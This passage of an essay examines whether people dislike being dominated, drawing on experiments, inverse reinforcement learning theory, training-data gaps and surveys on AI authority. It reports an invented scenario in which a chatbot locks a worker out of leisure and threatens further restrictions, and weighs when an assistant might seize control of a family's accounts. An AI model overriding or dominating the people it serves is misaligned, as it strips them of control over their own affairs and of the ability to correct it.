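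Milgram's experimenter had no power over the participants, which may be the most important fact for the question of domination. They had already received their $4.50 and could leave. The sweating and trembling that Milgram described probably came from hurting a stranger, not from taking instructions. His experiments are therefore weak evidence of how people feel under a master who can punish them. The exception is the fourth prompt, in which the experimenter claimed that kind of power, and the claim backfired.

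### Toddlers and winners who use force

If the aversion is part of human nature, some trace of it might appear before children have learned much about politics. Ashley Thomas and colleagues (2018) showed American toddlers of 21 to 31 months two puppets trying to cross a stage in opposite directions. When one puppet bowed and let the other pass, most toddlers reached for the winner. But when the winner got past by knocking the other puppet down, most reached for the loser. Toddlers seem to like winners whom others defer to and dislike those who win by force.

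Francesco Margoni, Renée Baillargeon and Luca Surian (2018) found that children of 21 months also seem to distinguish obedience based on respect from obedience based on fear. They showed the children cartoons in which a character gave a group an order and then left. How long the children looked at each ending suggested that they expected the group to keep obeying a respected leader, but to obey a bully only while the bully was present.

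In both experiments the children were watching others, so they may have disliked the violence itself, or preferred the safer puppet to play with, without minding that someone was in charge. Thomas and Sarnecka (2019) found that younger infants, at 10 to 16 months, chose the puppet that gave way even when there was no force. The liking for winners evidently develops during the second year. Without studies of toddlers from societies where elders or chiefs command more openly, no one can say how much of it children learn at home.

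### How far the samples reach

The experiments that best isolate a dislike of control took place in a few rich countries, mainly with students. Most of those on control and decision rights were done in Switzerland, Germany, France and Japan. Online recruitment brings in more nationalities, but participants are still people who have a computer and time to earn small sums on it.

Freundt and Herz, in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, measured how much people value choosing for themselves, using large samples of the general population in nine countries. The preference was widespread but differed starkly between countries. The differences were related to power distance, the index that depends partly on how afraid employees are of their bosses, and not to individualism. Nine countries can give only a hint that people's experience of authority may matter more than the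 usual contrast between individualist and collectivist cultures. Ferreira et al., in *Freedom counts*, asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare sets of options as outside observers. An overwhelming majority valued freedom of choice for its own sake. But someone who wants others to have options may not object to being under somebody's power, so this is better evidence of a shared ideal than of an aversion to being dominated.

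Researchers have run economic games in dozens of small-scale societies, but mostly games about sharing, in which people may refuse an offer or take food for several reasons. The results cover a broader range of societies than the experiments in rich countries, but are less clear about people's motives. Neither kind of evidence supports the claim that every person is averse to being dominated, since more than a quarter of Freundt and colleagues' participants would pay to have someone else choose. The aversion could still be found in every society, though not in everyone.

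Their method would suit a forager camp better than most methods would, because it needs only two things that a person values equally. A researcher could show a Hadza woman two portions of food that she likes equally and ask how much of either she would give up to choose between them herself rather than let a neighbour choose for her. Repeating the question with a coin toss in place of the neighbour would show whether she minded the neighbour's power or only wanted to choose.

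## What a learner could infer from watching conflicts

An experimenter can vary the stakes and replace a person with a coin toss. A machine that learned about people by watching revolts, strikes and resignations could do neither. It would see only what people did in situations that others had arranged, often the masters and employers they might have wanted to be rid of.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

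In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which is a rule for scoring what happens, and a system learns by trial and error to earn a high score. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, the system watches someone act and looks for a reward function that would explain the actions. Economists had been estimating people's preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s, as Rawat and Rust explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and the mathematics is nearly the same.

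The method works well for route planning. Researchers used it to estimate travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and the routes they recommended were 16 to 24 per cent better by their measure. In an earlier study of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, it correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of routes. Drivers are an easy case because nearly all of them want to arrive quickly and safely, and nobody punishes them for taking a different street.

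Besides a record of behaviour, the system needs a description of the situation, including what each action is likely to lead to. It also needs a planner, which is the assumed rule by which a person turns aims into actions, errors included. The simplest planner always picks the best action. A more common one is noisily rational, which means that people usually choose well but sometimes slip:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × *value of the action*)

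The larger β is, the more reliably the person picks the better action.

Here is a simple planner for someone deciding whether to revolt against a master. The person revolts if

q(a + g) > (1 − q)c

where q is the chance of success, a is how much the person dislikes being subordinate, g is the material gain from winning and c is the cost of failure. Take someone with a = 10, g = 0 and c = 5. When q is 0.1, the left side is 1 and the right side is 4.5, so this person submits. When q is 0.5, the left side is 5 and the right side is 2.5, so the same person revolts. If the person is noisily rational with β = 1, the chance of a revolt is about 92 per cent at even odds and 3 per cent at the poor odds.

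### Two motives for the same revolt

Someone with a = 0 and g = 10 does not mind having a master but wants the master's silver. This person submits and revolts in exactly the same situations as the first person, because the rule contains only the sum of a and g. If winning always brings freedom and silver together, a learner could watch both people through a hundred revolts at different odds and still not be able to tell them apart.

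Even the sum a + g is hard to estimate. Submission at q = 0.1 shows only that it is at most 45, and revolt at q = 0.5 shows only that it is more than 5. To find the true value of 10, the learner would have to see the person choose when q is close to 1/3, where the decision changes.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this ambiguity from a harmless one about units. Doubling a, g and c would change nobody's conduct, so a learner can never work out from behaviour the units in which a person's wants should be measured. They think this hardly matters, just as it does not matter whether someone counts in dollars or cents. The serious ambiguity arises when situations do not separate one motive from another, and a learner can remove it by choosing better situations. Amin and Singh prove that a learner free to set up any situation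 needs only a small number of them.

A learner that studies history cannot run experiments. It can distinguish a desire for freedom from a desire for plunder only if some past revolt offered one without the other. Amin and Singh's proof also assumes that the person always acts optimally, which is a strong assumption about frightened people with little information.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

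A servant who obeys every order for years could fit any of three descriptions. He may be content and rational, with a = 0 and no reason to revolt. He may be resentful and afraid, with a = 10 and a one-in-ten chance of success. Or he may be resentful and mistaken about the odds, believing his chance is one in ten when it is even because most of the other servants would join him.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is much more general. For any behaviour and any set of aims, some planner would produce that behaviour from those aims. This is because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour regardless of what the person wants. A learner that knows nothing about the servant's planner therefore cannot rule out any aim. Watching him for longer does not help, because the result holds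 even if the learner knows what he would do in every situation.

Scientists usually deal with such a problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would describe a planner and a set of aims. By this measure, some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The servant wants nothing at all and obeys out of pure habit.
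- He wants, at every moment, to do exactly what he is doing.
- He hates everything he does and always chooses the action he likes least.

Each of these needs little more than a list of what the servant does plus one short instruction. No explanation can be much shorter than the list, because any complete explanation can generate it. A sensible explanation has to include more, such as how much he resents his master and how fear affects his judgement of the odds.

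The preference for simplicity also fails to distinguish any set of aims from its opposite. An alternative account of the servant could reverse all his wants and assume that he acts to get as little of what he wants as possible. The two reversals cancel out, so this account predicts the same behaviour as the correct one, and its program is only slightly longer. A learner that relied on simplicity could not tell a servant who hates subordination from one who loves it and always acts against his own wishes.

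The claim that sensible explanations are more complex is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that people disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and that nobody has found a simple formula in thousands of years of trying. Their measure of complexity also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a strange language in which the correct explanation is very short. But the argument about opposite aims does not need the conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone cannot identify the correct explanation.

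Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or how rational they are, and that observation alone cannot supply them. They call these normative assumptions. People must share some of them, since they often agree about one another's motives.

A practical engineer could say that any learner would be built to assume that people broadly pursue what they want. That assumption rules out the explanation that the servant always acts against his own wishes. It also counts against the explanation that he is resentful and mistaken, since he would then be missing a good chance to get what he wants. But it doesn't help the learner decide whether he is content or frightened, because he would be acting sensibly in either case. A learner studying domination would therefore find it harder to tell the ordinary explanations apart than to rule out the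 absurd ones.

### A thousand subordinates

The same difficulty affects estimates of how common the aversion is. Suppose there are 1,000 subordinates, of whom 600 dislike being subordinate (a = 10) and 400 do not mind (a = 0). None would gain materially from revolting (g = 0), and each would lose 5 if they revolted and failed. A tenth of each group have even odds of success, and everyone else has a one-in-ten chance. Only the 60 who dislike their position and have even odds revolt.

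| How the learner uses what it sees | Share of people it takes to be averse |
|---|---|
| Looks only at people who revolted | 100% |
| Treats everyone's conduct as a free choice | 6% |
| Looks only at people who had even odds | 60% |

A machine that learned from histories of famous revolts would produce an estimate close to the first row, and one that learned from records of ordinary working days would produce an estimate close to the second. Only the last method gives the right answer, and it needs information that chronicles rarely contain. If the learner wrongly believed that 200 people had even odds, when only 100 did, it would estimate 30 per cent.

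Other complications would mislead even a learner that knew the odds. Suppose that 100 of the 400 indifferent people want the master's property (g = 10). Ten of them have even odds and join in, so 70 people revolt and the estimate rises to 70 per cent. Or suppose instead that masters keep a closer watch on people who seem resentful, so that only 30 of the 600 averse people have even odds. The learner then sees 30 revolts among 70 people with even odds and estimates 43 per cent.

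Seeing a person obey should barely change a learner's initial estimate of how likely that person is to be averse to being dominated. Of the 940 people who submit in the original example, 540 are averse, which is 57 per cent, so the estimate should fall only from 60 to 57 per cent. A learner that started at 90 per cent would end at 89, and one that started at 10 would end at 9.

A human universal might give the learner a useful starting point. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, propose that a value learner should start from drives that humans share with other mammals and then refine its assumptions by observing people. A better starting point would let it learn from fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes while learning. Their informal list of such drives includes attachment, anger, playfulness and territoriality, but not a dislike of being dominated. A designer could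 add that dislike, but if the learner then reported that quiet subordinates resent their masters, it would be repeating the designer's assumption, not discovering something new.

### Errors about odds, patience and beliefs

A learner might have roughly the right planner and still be badly wrong about a person's aims. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the fullest analysis of when this happens. It covers the three standard planners: one that always acts optimally and two that allow for randomness in different ways.

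They found that ambiguity about a person's aims does no harm as long as the learner uses its conclusions in the environment where it learned them. A learner that mistook a love of freedom for a love of silver would still predict the next revolt correctly if that revolt offered both. But it could be badly wrong in a new environment. If the master shared out his silver to keep the peace, the learner would predict calm, but people might still revolt because they wanted freedom.

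Skalse and Abate also show that a slight error about the effects of actions can produce a very large error in the inferred aims. In the revolt example, this means an error about q. Suppose a woman will revolt as soon as her chance of success reaches 2 per cent. With c = 5, her a + g must be 245. A learner that believed the chance was 5 per cent would infer an a + g of 95, so an error of three percentage points would make it miss more than half of what she feels.

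The same is true of patience. Suppose a man's dislike of subordination is 1 unit for each year he lives under a master, and he weights each future year at 80 per cent of the one before. All those years together count as 5 units. At 90 per cent, they would count as 10. If he submits when q is 0.4, a learner that assumes the 90 per cent figure would conclude that his dislike is at most 0.75 a year, when it is actually 1. In the worst case, the error can be large no matter how close the assumed rate is to the true one.

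People also tend to be more impatient about the near future than the distant future, a pattern known as hyperbolic discounting. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that inverse reinforcement learning generally cannot recover enough about such people's aims to determine what would be best for them. This matters for revolt because the danger comes at once and most of the benefit comes later.

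These results concern worst cases, and ordinary cases may be milder. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan (2021) found in an experiment that a wrong planner can cause large errors, but that the errors shrink as the planner becomes more accurate. Skalse and Abate's proofs also concern a single person acting alone, so they probably understate how hard it is to learn from revolts, where each person's odds depend on what everyone else decides.

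People's beliefs are a separate problem. Most methods assume that people know the true odds, and Rawat and Rust point out that even methods that never estimate the odds rely on this assumption. The mistaken servant has an even chance and does not take it, so a learner that makes this assumption concludes that his a + g is at most 5, when it is 10.

Behaviour alone cannot reveal both what people want and what they believe. Rawat and Rust calculate that if a person faces ten situations with two possible actions in each, a complete record of behaviour provides 10 numbers, but a full description of the person's wants, beliefs and patience contains 211. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) assumes that an observer can only partly identify an agent's picture of the world, and examines what range of actions remains possible as a result.

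Researchers who already know either what people want or what they believe can make progress on inferring the other from behavior. Economists have estimated what professional tennis players believe about their serves, because they can safely assume that the players want to win. Nobody can make an equally safe assumption about what a servant wants, because that is what the learner is trying to infer.

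### Learning people's mistakes from data

A system might learn how people plan instead of assuming it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people who moved around a grid looking for rewarding squares. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, or were over- or underconfident about where a step would take them. The underconfident ones took long detours around dangers they were unlikely to meet, like a servant who overestimates the danger of revolting.

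The researchers then measured how much reward a system could collect for these people using the aims it had inferred. A system that assumed perfect planning got 67 per cent of the maximum on average, and one that assumed noisy rationality got 80 per cent. Systems that learned how people plan did better. One got about 90 per cent after first seeing people perform tasks whose rewards it knew, and another got 86 per cent by first assuming that people plan almost perfectly and then adjusting that assumption.

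Learning a planner also gave worse results when the simulated person planned perfectly. A system with an exact model of that person got 98.1 per cent, while the learning systems got only 86 to 87 per cent because their neural networks planned imprecisely. When the researchers removed the assumption that people start out nearly rational, the second system got less than 3 per cent. Data helped the system improve on a reasonable assumption, but it still needed one to start from, which fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument well.

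*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also relies on tasks with known rewards, but trains a system to infer aims directly from behaviour, without building a planner first. Either approach could help researchers study domination. They could learn how someone handles risk from small bets, then use that to interpret the person's obedience at work. But people may handle the two kinds of risk differently, and someone who bets calmly may panic at the thought of a whipping. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that people have the same biases across different tasks.

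People also learn from experience. A village that has seen one revolt fail may stay quiet for a generation. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on imperfect people assumed that their way of acting stays fixed. A learner that assumed this might conclude that the villagers had come to accept their lord, when they had only revised their estimate of q.

### Observations that would separate the motives

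Amin and Singh's advice to look for better situations holds even if people are not perfectly rational. The table shows how four people with different motives would respond to four new situations. All four have poor odds and currently obey.

| Situation | Content | Dislikes being subordinate | Wants the master's goods | Wants the master's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving becomes cheap and safe but brings no profit | Stays | Leaves | Stays | Stays |
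| Someone asks anonymously whether they would like the master gone | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The master gives away his goods, and the odds of revolt become even | Obeys | Revolts | Obeys | Revolts |
| The odds become even, but a revolt would bring only freedom, with no goods and no one in charge | Obeys | Revolts | Obeys | Obeys |

Easy exit is the most useful of these, because it is informative even where revolt is hopeless. Economists already use a similar method. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read fiction in instalments and can stop at any time. The researchers assumed that stopping was worth zero, which gave them a fixed point for measuring how much readers valued continuing. A servant's option to leave could provide a similar fixed point, but only if the learner knew what life elsewhere was worth to the servant. The evidence is clearest when people leave for something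 plainly worse, as did the cook in South Carolina who turned down higher pay to get away from her former mistress.

When people are anonymous, a learner can see that they are discontented but not why, since an ambitious rival would also like the master gone. If the master is generous, the learner can separate greed from the other motives. A generous master also helps the learner tell the weaker form of the aversion from the stronger, because someone who still wants to leave a master who is both generous and kind is probably objecting to his power. The best test of whether a rebel wants to end domination or take it over is how he responds to freedom without the chance to rule, but there are few clear historical examples, because successful rebels usually do get that chance.

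None of these would reveal the mistaken servant, who would keep obeying at even odds because he doesn't know the odds are even. Someone would have to ask him what he thinks his chances are, or tell him the truth and see whether he changes his mind. The table also leaves out the wish to run one's own life, which would produce the same answers as a dislike of being subordinate. Separating the two would take something like the experiment that replaced another person's choice with a coin toss. Even in the laboratory, people who refuse a low offer may want equal shares or may be rejecting an inferior position.

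### Whether language models escape the problem

Large language models learn mainly by predicting text that includes complaints, diaries, testimony and novels as well as accounts of who revolted. This gives them an advantage over a system that learns only from people's actions. On its own, Frederick Douglass's escape from slavery could be explained by a dislike of beatings, a wish for wages or a hatred of having a master. But he also wrote about his reasons, so a reader can tell which mattered most to him.

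Text also contains millions of explanations of other people's behaviour. If people share normative assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann argue, a model could learn them from these explanations. It might then consider, much as a thoughtful person would, that a silent servant may be afraid.

But writing is also behaviour, and people have reasons for what they write. A petition that praises a king may express loyalty or fear, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies to the petitioner's words as much as to his actions. The model still needs an assumption about when people mean what they say. Assuming sincerity is fairly safe for a private diary but unsafe for a letter that a master will read. Most of what subordinates said among themselves, which James Scott calls the hidden transcript, was never written down. Developers also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, but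 many raters are paid to follow a company's guidelines, so their ratings partly reflect what they were told to prefer.

Selection is a problem for text too. Suppose ten of the 1,000 subordinates escape and write memoirs about how much they hated having a master. Their ten former masters also write memoirs, all insisting that their servants were happy. A model that gave each book equal weight would find opinion evenly divided. This would be close to the true figure of 60 per cent only by luck, because the books don't fairly represent the people who stayed.

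### How well models reproduce values across cultures

Researchers usually test a model's knowledge of human values by comparing its answers with surveys. Yan Tao and colleagues compared the answers of five OpenAI models with survey data from 107 countries and territories in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024). Without further instructions, the models answered like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the newer models were told to answer as someone from a particular country or territory, their answers moved closer to the local survey results in 71 to 81 per cent of cases. These models are now old, and later ones may do better.

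Researchers have since extended such tests to newer models and other kinds of question. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests whether naming a country moves models' answers towards that country's. It puts 101 questions based on the World Values Survey to four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and covers 13 countries in seven languages. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) examines whether models simulate some countries' values better than others'. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) uses invented personal dilemmas instead of survey questions and looks for individualist or collectivist bias in the models' advice.

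All three use the survey's 2017–2022 wave as their standard, and the survey has no direct question about domination, which limits what they can show about it. The 13 countries include China, where many people seem to overstate their support for the government when an interviewer asks. A model that matched the Chinese answers perfectly would have learned what people say in public, including what they say out of caution.

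*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* defends the use of surveys on the grounds that no other source covers so many countries in a comparable form. That is a fair defence for research on values in general, but for aversion to being dominated, a better test would be to have models predict what people do when leaving becomes easy or when nobody can trace their answers, and compare the predictions with what happened.

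The contrast between individualism and collectivism may also be the wrong one to study. In the nine-country experiment on choosing for oneself, differences between countries were related to power distance, not individualism. A model could therefore give equally good advice to individualists and collectivists and still misjudge how much people mind a domineering boss.

### Whose complaints are missing

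A model can learn only from complaints that someone wrote down and put where a developer could collect them. *Alignment Debt* (2025) cites research showing that the available text reflects who publishes online and in which languages, rather than the full range of human knowledge. Common Crawl, the most widely used collection of web pages for training large models, covers languages roughly in proportion to their presence online. *Structural Silence* (2026) reports that Bengali's presence there is much smaller than its number of speakers would suggest.

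Bengali's case is not unusual. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) counts 27 per cent of languages with many speakers as nearly absent from the digital collections that models learn from. According to *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026), the number of speakers explains only about 30 per cent of the variation in how many language models a language has. The languages furthest behind are mostly spoken in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East.

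Past domination may be one cause of the gaps. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) finds that computers fully support only 29 of 300 writing systems. Fukui proposes that empires reduced the number of people who used certain scripts, which left less text online and made models worse at processing it. He calls the evidence for this explanation suggestive, since it rests on 45 cases. If he is right, models learn least about foreign rule from some of the peoples who experienced it most.

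Much of the best evidence about resistance to domination comes from peoples who wrote little or nothing. A model learns about the Hadza and the !Kung mainly from the same few anthropologists Boehm relied on. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* similarly notes that digital collections largely leave out African languages with rich oral traditions.

Counting languages also misses differences between people who speak the same one. *Structural Silence* notes that a household in Bangladesh may count as connected because it has one smartphone, even though some of its members can hardly use it. A wife or servant who has to ask for the phone is unlikely to post a complaint about the person who owns it. In English, too, employers have probably written more about their servants than servants have about their employers.

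These gaps could bias a model in either direction. People in free and wealthy countries write a lot online and can usually complain about their bosses safely, so a model might overestimate how much everyone else objects to authority. Or it might underestimate the aversion, because the people under the harshest domination are the least able to publish. More text of the same kind would not show which error was larger.

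The gaps may also become harder to notice. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) warns that omissions could become permanent as developers retrain models on text that other models wrote. One model might guess what a Bengali housemaid thinks of her employer, and a later model might learn from that guess as if she had written it.

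## What an AI could safely do with the assumption

A system cannot establish from behaviour alone that people dislike being dominated, so its designers would have to give it that assumption. The assumption could help the system to decide how to treat someone whose wishes it doesn't know, to predict resistance, or to interpret people's protests and silences. A mistake would cause different harm in each case.

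### Restraint as a default

Suppose an assistant that manages a family's accounts could save everyone time by taking full control, so that nobody could overrule it. It does not know whether a particular member of the family would mind. If it holds back and that person would not have minded, the wasted time counts as a cost of 1. If it takes control and the person does mind, the cost is 20. Where *p* is the chance that the person minds, the expected costs are

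holding back: 1 × (1 − *p*)

taking control: 20 × *p*

Holding back is better when 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above 1/21, or about 5 per cent. For other losses, the threshold is the loss from needless restraint divided by the sum of the two losses.

| Cost of needless restraint | Cost of dominating someone who minds | Restraint is better if the chance that the person minds is above |
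|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5% |
| 1 | 5 | 17% |
| 5 | 20 | 20% |
| 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 40 | 20 | 67% |

This kind of default does not require aversion to domination to be universal. In the first row, it would be right even if nine in ten people were happy to have a master. The share who mind is probably much higher than one in ten, since just over half of the participants in the lottery experiment by Freundt and colleagues would pay to stop someone else from choosing for them. Choosing between lotteries is very different from living under unchecked power, but the tipping point is 5 per cent, so the estimate can be far off without changing the decision.

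The figure of 20 is a judgement that depends on how long the control lasts and how much it covers. If the family could take back control at any moment, the harm from a mistake might be only 2, and the tipping point would rise to a third. But a family that can do this has an effective check on the assistant, which therefore no longer dominates them. So restraint usually means acting in a way that leaves somebody able to overrule the system, rather than doing nothing.

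### Where the default fails

The calculation assumes that holding back leaves people free. Suppose instead that a husband controls all the household's money and keeps some of it from his wife, which does her 5 units of harm. Having a master does her another 20 units if she minds it, whether the master is her husband or the assistant. If *p* is the probability that she minds, her expected harm is 20*p* + 5 if the assistant holds back and 20*p* if it takes over the accounts. Taking over is better whatever the value of *p*, because her dislike of having a master adds the same amount to both totals.

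There is usually a better option than either of two masters. The assistant might help the wife open her own account, with a loss to her of 2 in trouble and delay. That is better than a takeover whenever the chance that she minds having a master is above 10 per cent. Designers have good reason to make a system look for such options first, because almost any seizure of power can be described as rescuing somebody from a bully. If a takeover is the only way to help, it could at least end at a time fixed in advance, as the Cheyenne police's authority ended with the buffalo hunt.

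Restraint also becomes a burden when a system has to ask about everything. An assistant that asked for approval of forty trivial payments might annoy its user enough to cause a loss of 40, as shown in the last row of the table. A spending limit that the user sets once and can change later would avoid most of the interruptions and still leave the user in charge.

### Forecasting resistance

A city government might ask an AI whether residents will obey a new official who can fine them at will. Assuming that people dislike being dominated would help the AI foresee trouble that a purely financial model would miss, but that assumption would not be enough by itself.

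The assumption becomes dangerous when somebody tells the system to reduce the resistance it forecasts. Suppose people value being free of a master at 10 units, would lose 5 if a revolt failed and have a 40 per cent chance of success. They revolt, because 0.4 × 10 is more than 0.6 × 5. The system could prevent the revolt by giving them a real check on the master. It could also double the punishment for failure, since 0.4 × 10 is less than 0.6 × 10, or cut their chance of success to 20 per cent by keeping them from talking to one another. These last two measures would leave people just as dominated, and a ruler would often find them easier.

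An accurate forecast of resistance is most useful to people who want to dominate others. Designers could limit this danger by having the system report why it predicts resistance as well as how much, and by never rewarding it for the absence of resistance alone.

### What silence is worth

A system that treats silence as consent will usually be wrong where complaining is dangerous. Making complaints safer would help, but less than one might expect. Suppose half of a group mind being controlled by the system, and 90 per cent of them say so when objecting is safe. Out of 100 people, 45 object and 55 stay silent, of whom 5 still mind. The chance that a silent person minds is therefore about 9 per cent, above the tipping point of 5 per cent. Silence in this group would justify taking control only if at least about 95 per cent of the people who mind said so.

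Few complaint procedures come close to that, and even fewer do when the system receiving the complaints also holds the power. If people protest, the system has good reason to stop and find out what is wrong, though the protesters may want higher pay or the ruler's job. It also has reason to ask people who stay silent, preferably through someone it does not control.

### Do people object to a machine?

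The evidence for the aversion concerns domination by other people. People might mind a machine less, because obeying it does not place them below another person. They might also mind it more, because they do not think a machine has any right to give orders. In laboratory experiments, students were as reluctant to hand a decision to a program as to a person, but people would pay only about half as much to avoid having a coin toss decide for them as to avoid having another person decide.

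For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people about seven invented conversations with a chatbot. In one, a worker asks for a leisure activity, but the AI blocks everything except work for 48 hours so that the worker will meet a deadline. When the worker objects, the AI threatens more restrictions and says, "Conformity to my plan is the only way forward." Twenty-one participants judged this bad behaviour, and the other seven had mixed views. Many described it as taking over or as a denial of rights.

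Most of those with mixed views wanted to know whether the worker had asked for the restriction or a manager had approved it. These are very different excuses, because a worker who asked to be kept from distractions is using the AI to carry out his own plan, while a manager's approval only means that the worker is under a human's control as well as the AI's.

The interviews are weak evidence of a special objection to domination. More people (25 of the 28) condemned an AI that gave nonsensical advice about writing a paper than condemned the restrictive AI. The restrictive AI was also rude, refused a request and actually interfered, so we can't tell from the interviews how people would feel about a polite system that had the same power but never used it. Banks also notes that few conservatives agreed to take part.

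### Surveys on AI that decides

The newest large American survey, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, gives clearer evidence about decisions that affect people's lives. It reports answers from 5,154 adults in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision on who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or faster medical treatment. About half (45 to 54 per cent, depending on the decision) wanted no AI involved at all. Yet most respondents were not avoiding AI altogether, since 72 per cent had used a major AI tool.

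People may reject an AI judge because they expect it to judge badly, rather than because they object to being dominated. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 Americans in April 2026 and found that 64 per cent had little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, dealt with this by asking people to suppose that AI decided more accurately than humans. Even then, 65.8 per cent of 1,103 participants in 69 countries said AI should never set the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6 per cent said it should never set a criminal sentence.

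The same participants also chose how they would like their community to make decisions. Only 3.7 per cent wanted an AI to decide for them, and only 8.4 per cent wanted a human to. About half wanted an AI to explain the issues while they decided for themselves. Most, then, did not want anyone, human or AI, to decide for them. This fits a dislike of being ruled, but it fits a wish to run one's own affairs equally well. The project recruited its participants online, and two-thirds were under 35, so the figures do not represent whole countries.

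A poll of young American voters seems to contradict this. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) surveyed 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 and was sponsored by the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. Forty-one per cent supported taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI control most public policy, while 49 per cent were opposed. More than a third would let an AI determine people's rights.

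Both samples were young, so the gap between 41 and 3.7 per cent probably comes from the questions rather than age. Young voters in the Rasmussen poll had to choose between an AI and their current lawmakers, with no option to decide for themselves. Someone who feels dominated by politicians might choose the AI and still object to being dominated. According to The Washington Times (2025), support was 55 per cent among conservatives and 28 per cent among liberals, which the sponsor attributed to conservatives being more cynical about institutions. Support for the idea also predates today's chatbots. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported that a quarter of Europeans in one survey would prefer AI to politicians for policy decisions.

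People may also think an AI would govern better without wanting it to govern. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 36.6 per cent of respondents thought AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives could, about ten times the share who wanted an AI to decide.

A sizeable minority may still accept unchecked power from a machine. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that 28 per cent of participants thought an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. Many of them may have been thinking of the chatbot rather than whoever controls it. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, found that 36.9 per cent of people distrusted AI companies but only 15.5 per cent distrusted their chatbots.

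### What people ask for unprompted

The questions in all of these surveys introduced the idea of AI being in charge. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) used a more open question, analysing answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries who had described in a few sentences how an AI should always behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and no other value reached 25 per cent.

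The trait that people most often rejected was influence over users' opinions, which 18 per cent opposed. Some wrote that the AI should "leave the decision to the human". Only 12 people wanted an AI to be influential, compared with 265 who did not, and just 5 per cent asked for obedience. The objections to influence are the closest the answers come to an objection to domination, but they also include complaints about political bias, and a person can dislike a slanted answer without feeling dominated.

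About four in five respondents did not say they minded being influenced, but answers averaged only 40 words, so leaving it out is weak evidence that they did not mind. The respondents were also English-speaking online workers, and two people coding the same answers agreed only moderately. The results are better evidence that people want different things from AI than of how many people want any one thing.

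### Evolved dislikes as a basis for values

Even if most people dislike being dominated, by machines as well as by each other, that does not settle whether an AI should avoid dominating them because of this dislike or for a reason that would hold without it.

Some writers ground human values in evolved dispositions. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that living things have values because they must keep themselves going. Natural selection gives them inner warnings that work faster than selection does. For instance, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. A dislike of being dominated could be such a warning, because a forager who objected only after a bully had taken his food might be too late.

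Basing an AI's values on evolved human dispositions has advantages for a designer. Researchers can study these dispositions, whereas philosophers have not agreed on a moral theory. People also share them, so an AI would be less likely to impose one culture's ideals on everyone else. But evolution seems to have produced a wish to dominate as well as an aversion to being dominated. If Boehm is right that people have both, an AI could not work out which one to serve from the fact that they evolved.

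One reason to favor people's desire not to be dominated over their desire to dominate is that everyone can satisfy the first at once. In a band of six hunters, all six can be free of a master, but only one can rule the others. This argument is good, but it appeals to fairness, and no fact about evolution establishes that an AI should be fair.

Heylighen also argues that language models pick up human values from text without acquiring a drive to dominate, because they have no body to protect and take their goals from users. Even if this is true, it is only partly reassuring. The AI in Banks's scenario locked a worker out of his own computer because it gave too much weight to a deadline, which required no love of power. A system could also hold unchecked power over people without any desire for it, as a master who inherited his slaves might.

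### Does its origin discredit the aversion?

An evolutionary explanation can also count against a value. Dale and Saad (2024) illustrate this in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief might still be true, but it is no longer justified. In a debunking argument, natural selection plays the role of the pill. It favours values that help organisms reproduce, whether or not those values are morally true, so the values it gave people are unjustified too.

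Applied to domination, the argument is that people would have evolved to resent a master whether or not having one is wrong, so their resentment is not evidence that it is wrong. This is a convincing objection to treating a widespread feeling as moral proof, but a much weaker objection to restraint as a default. Dislike of pain also evolved, and hurting someone is still bad for that person. The assistant holds back because the person it is dealing with may mind being dominated, and that reason applies wherever the feeling came from.

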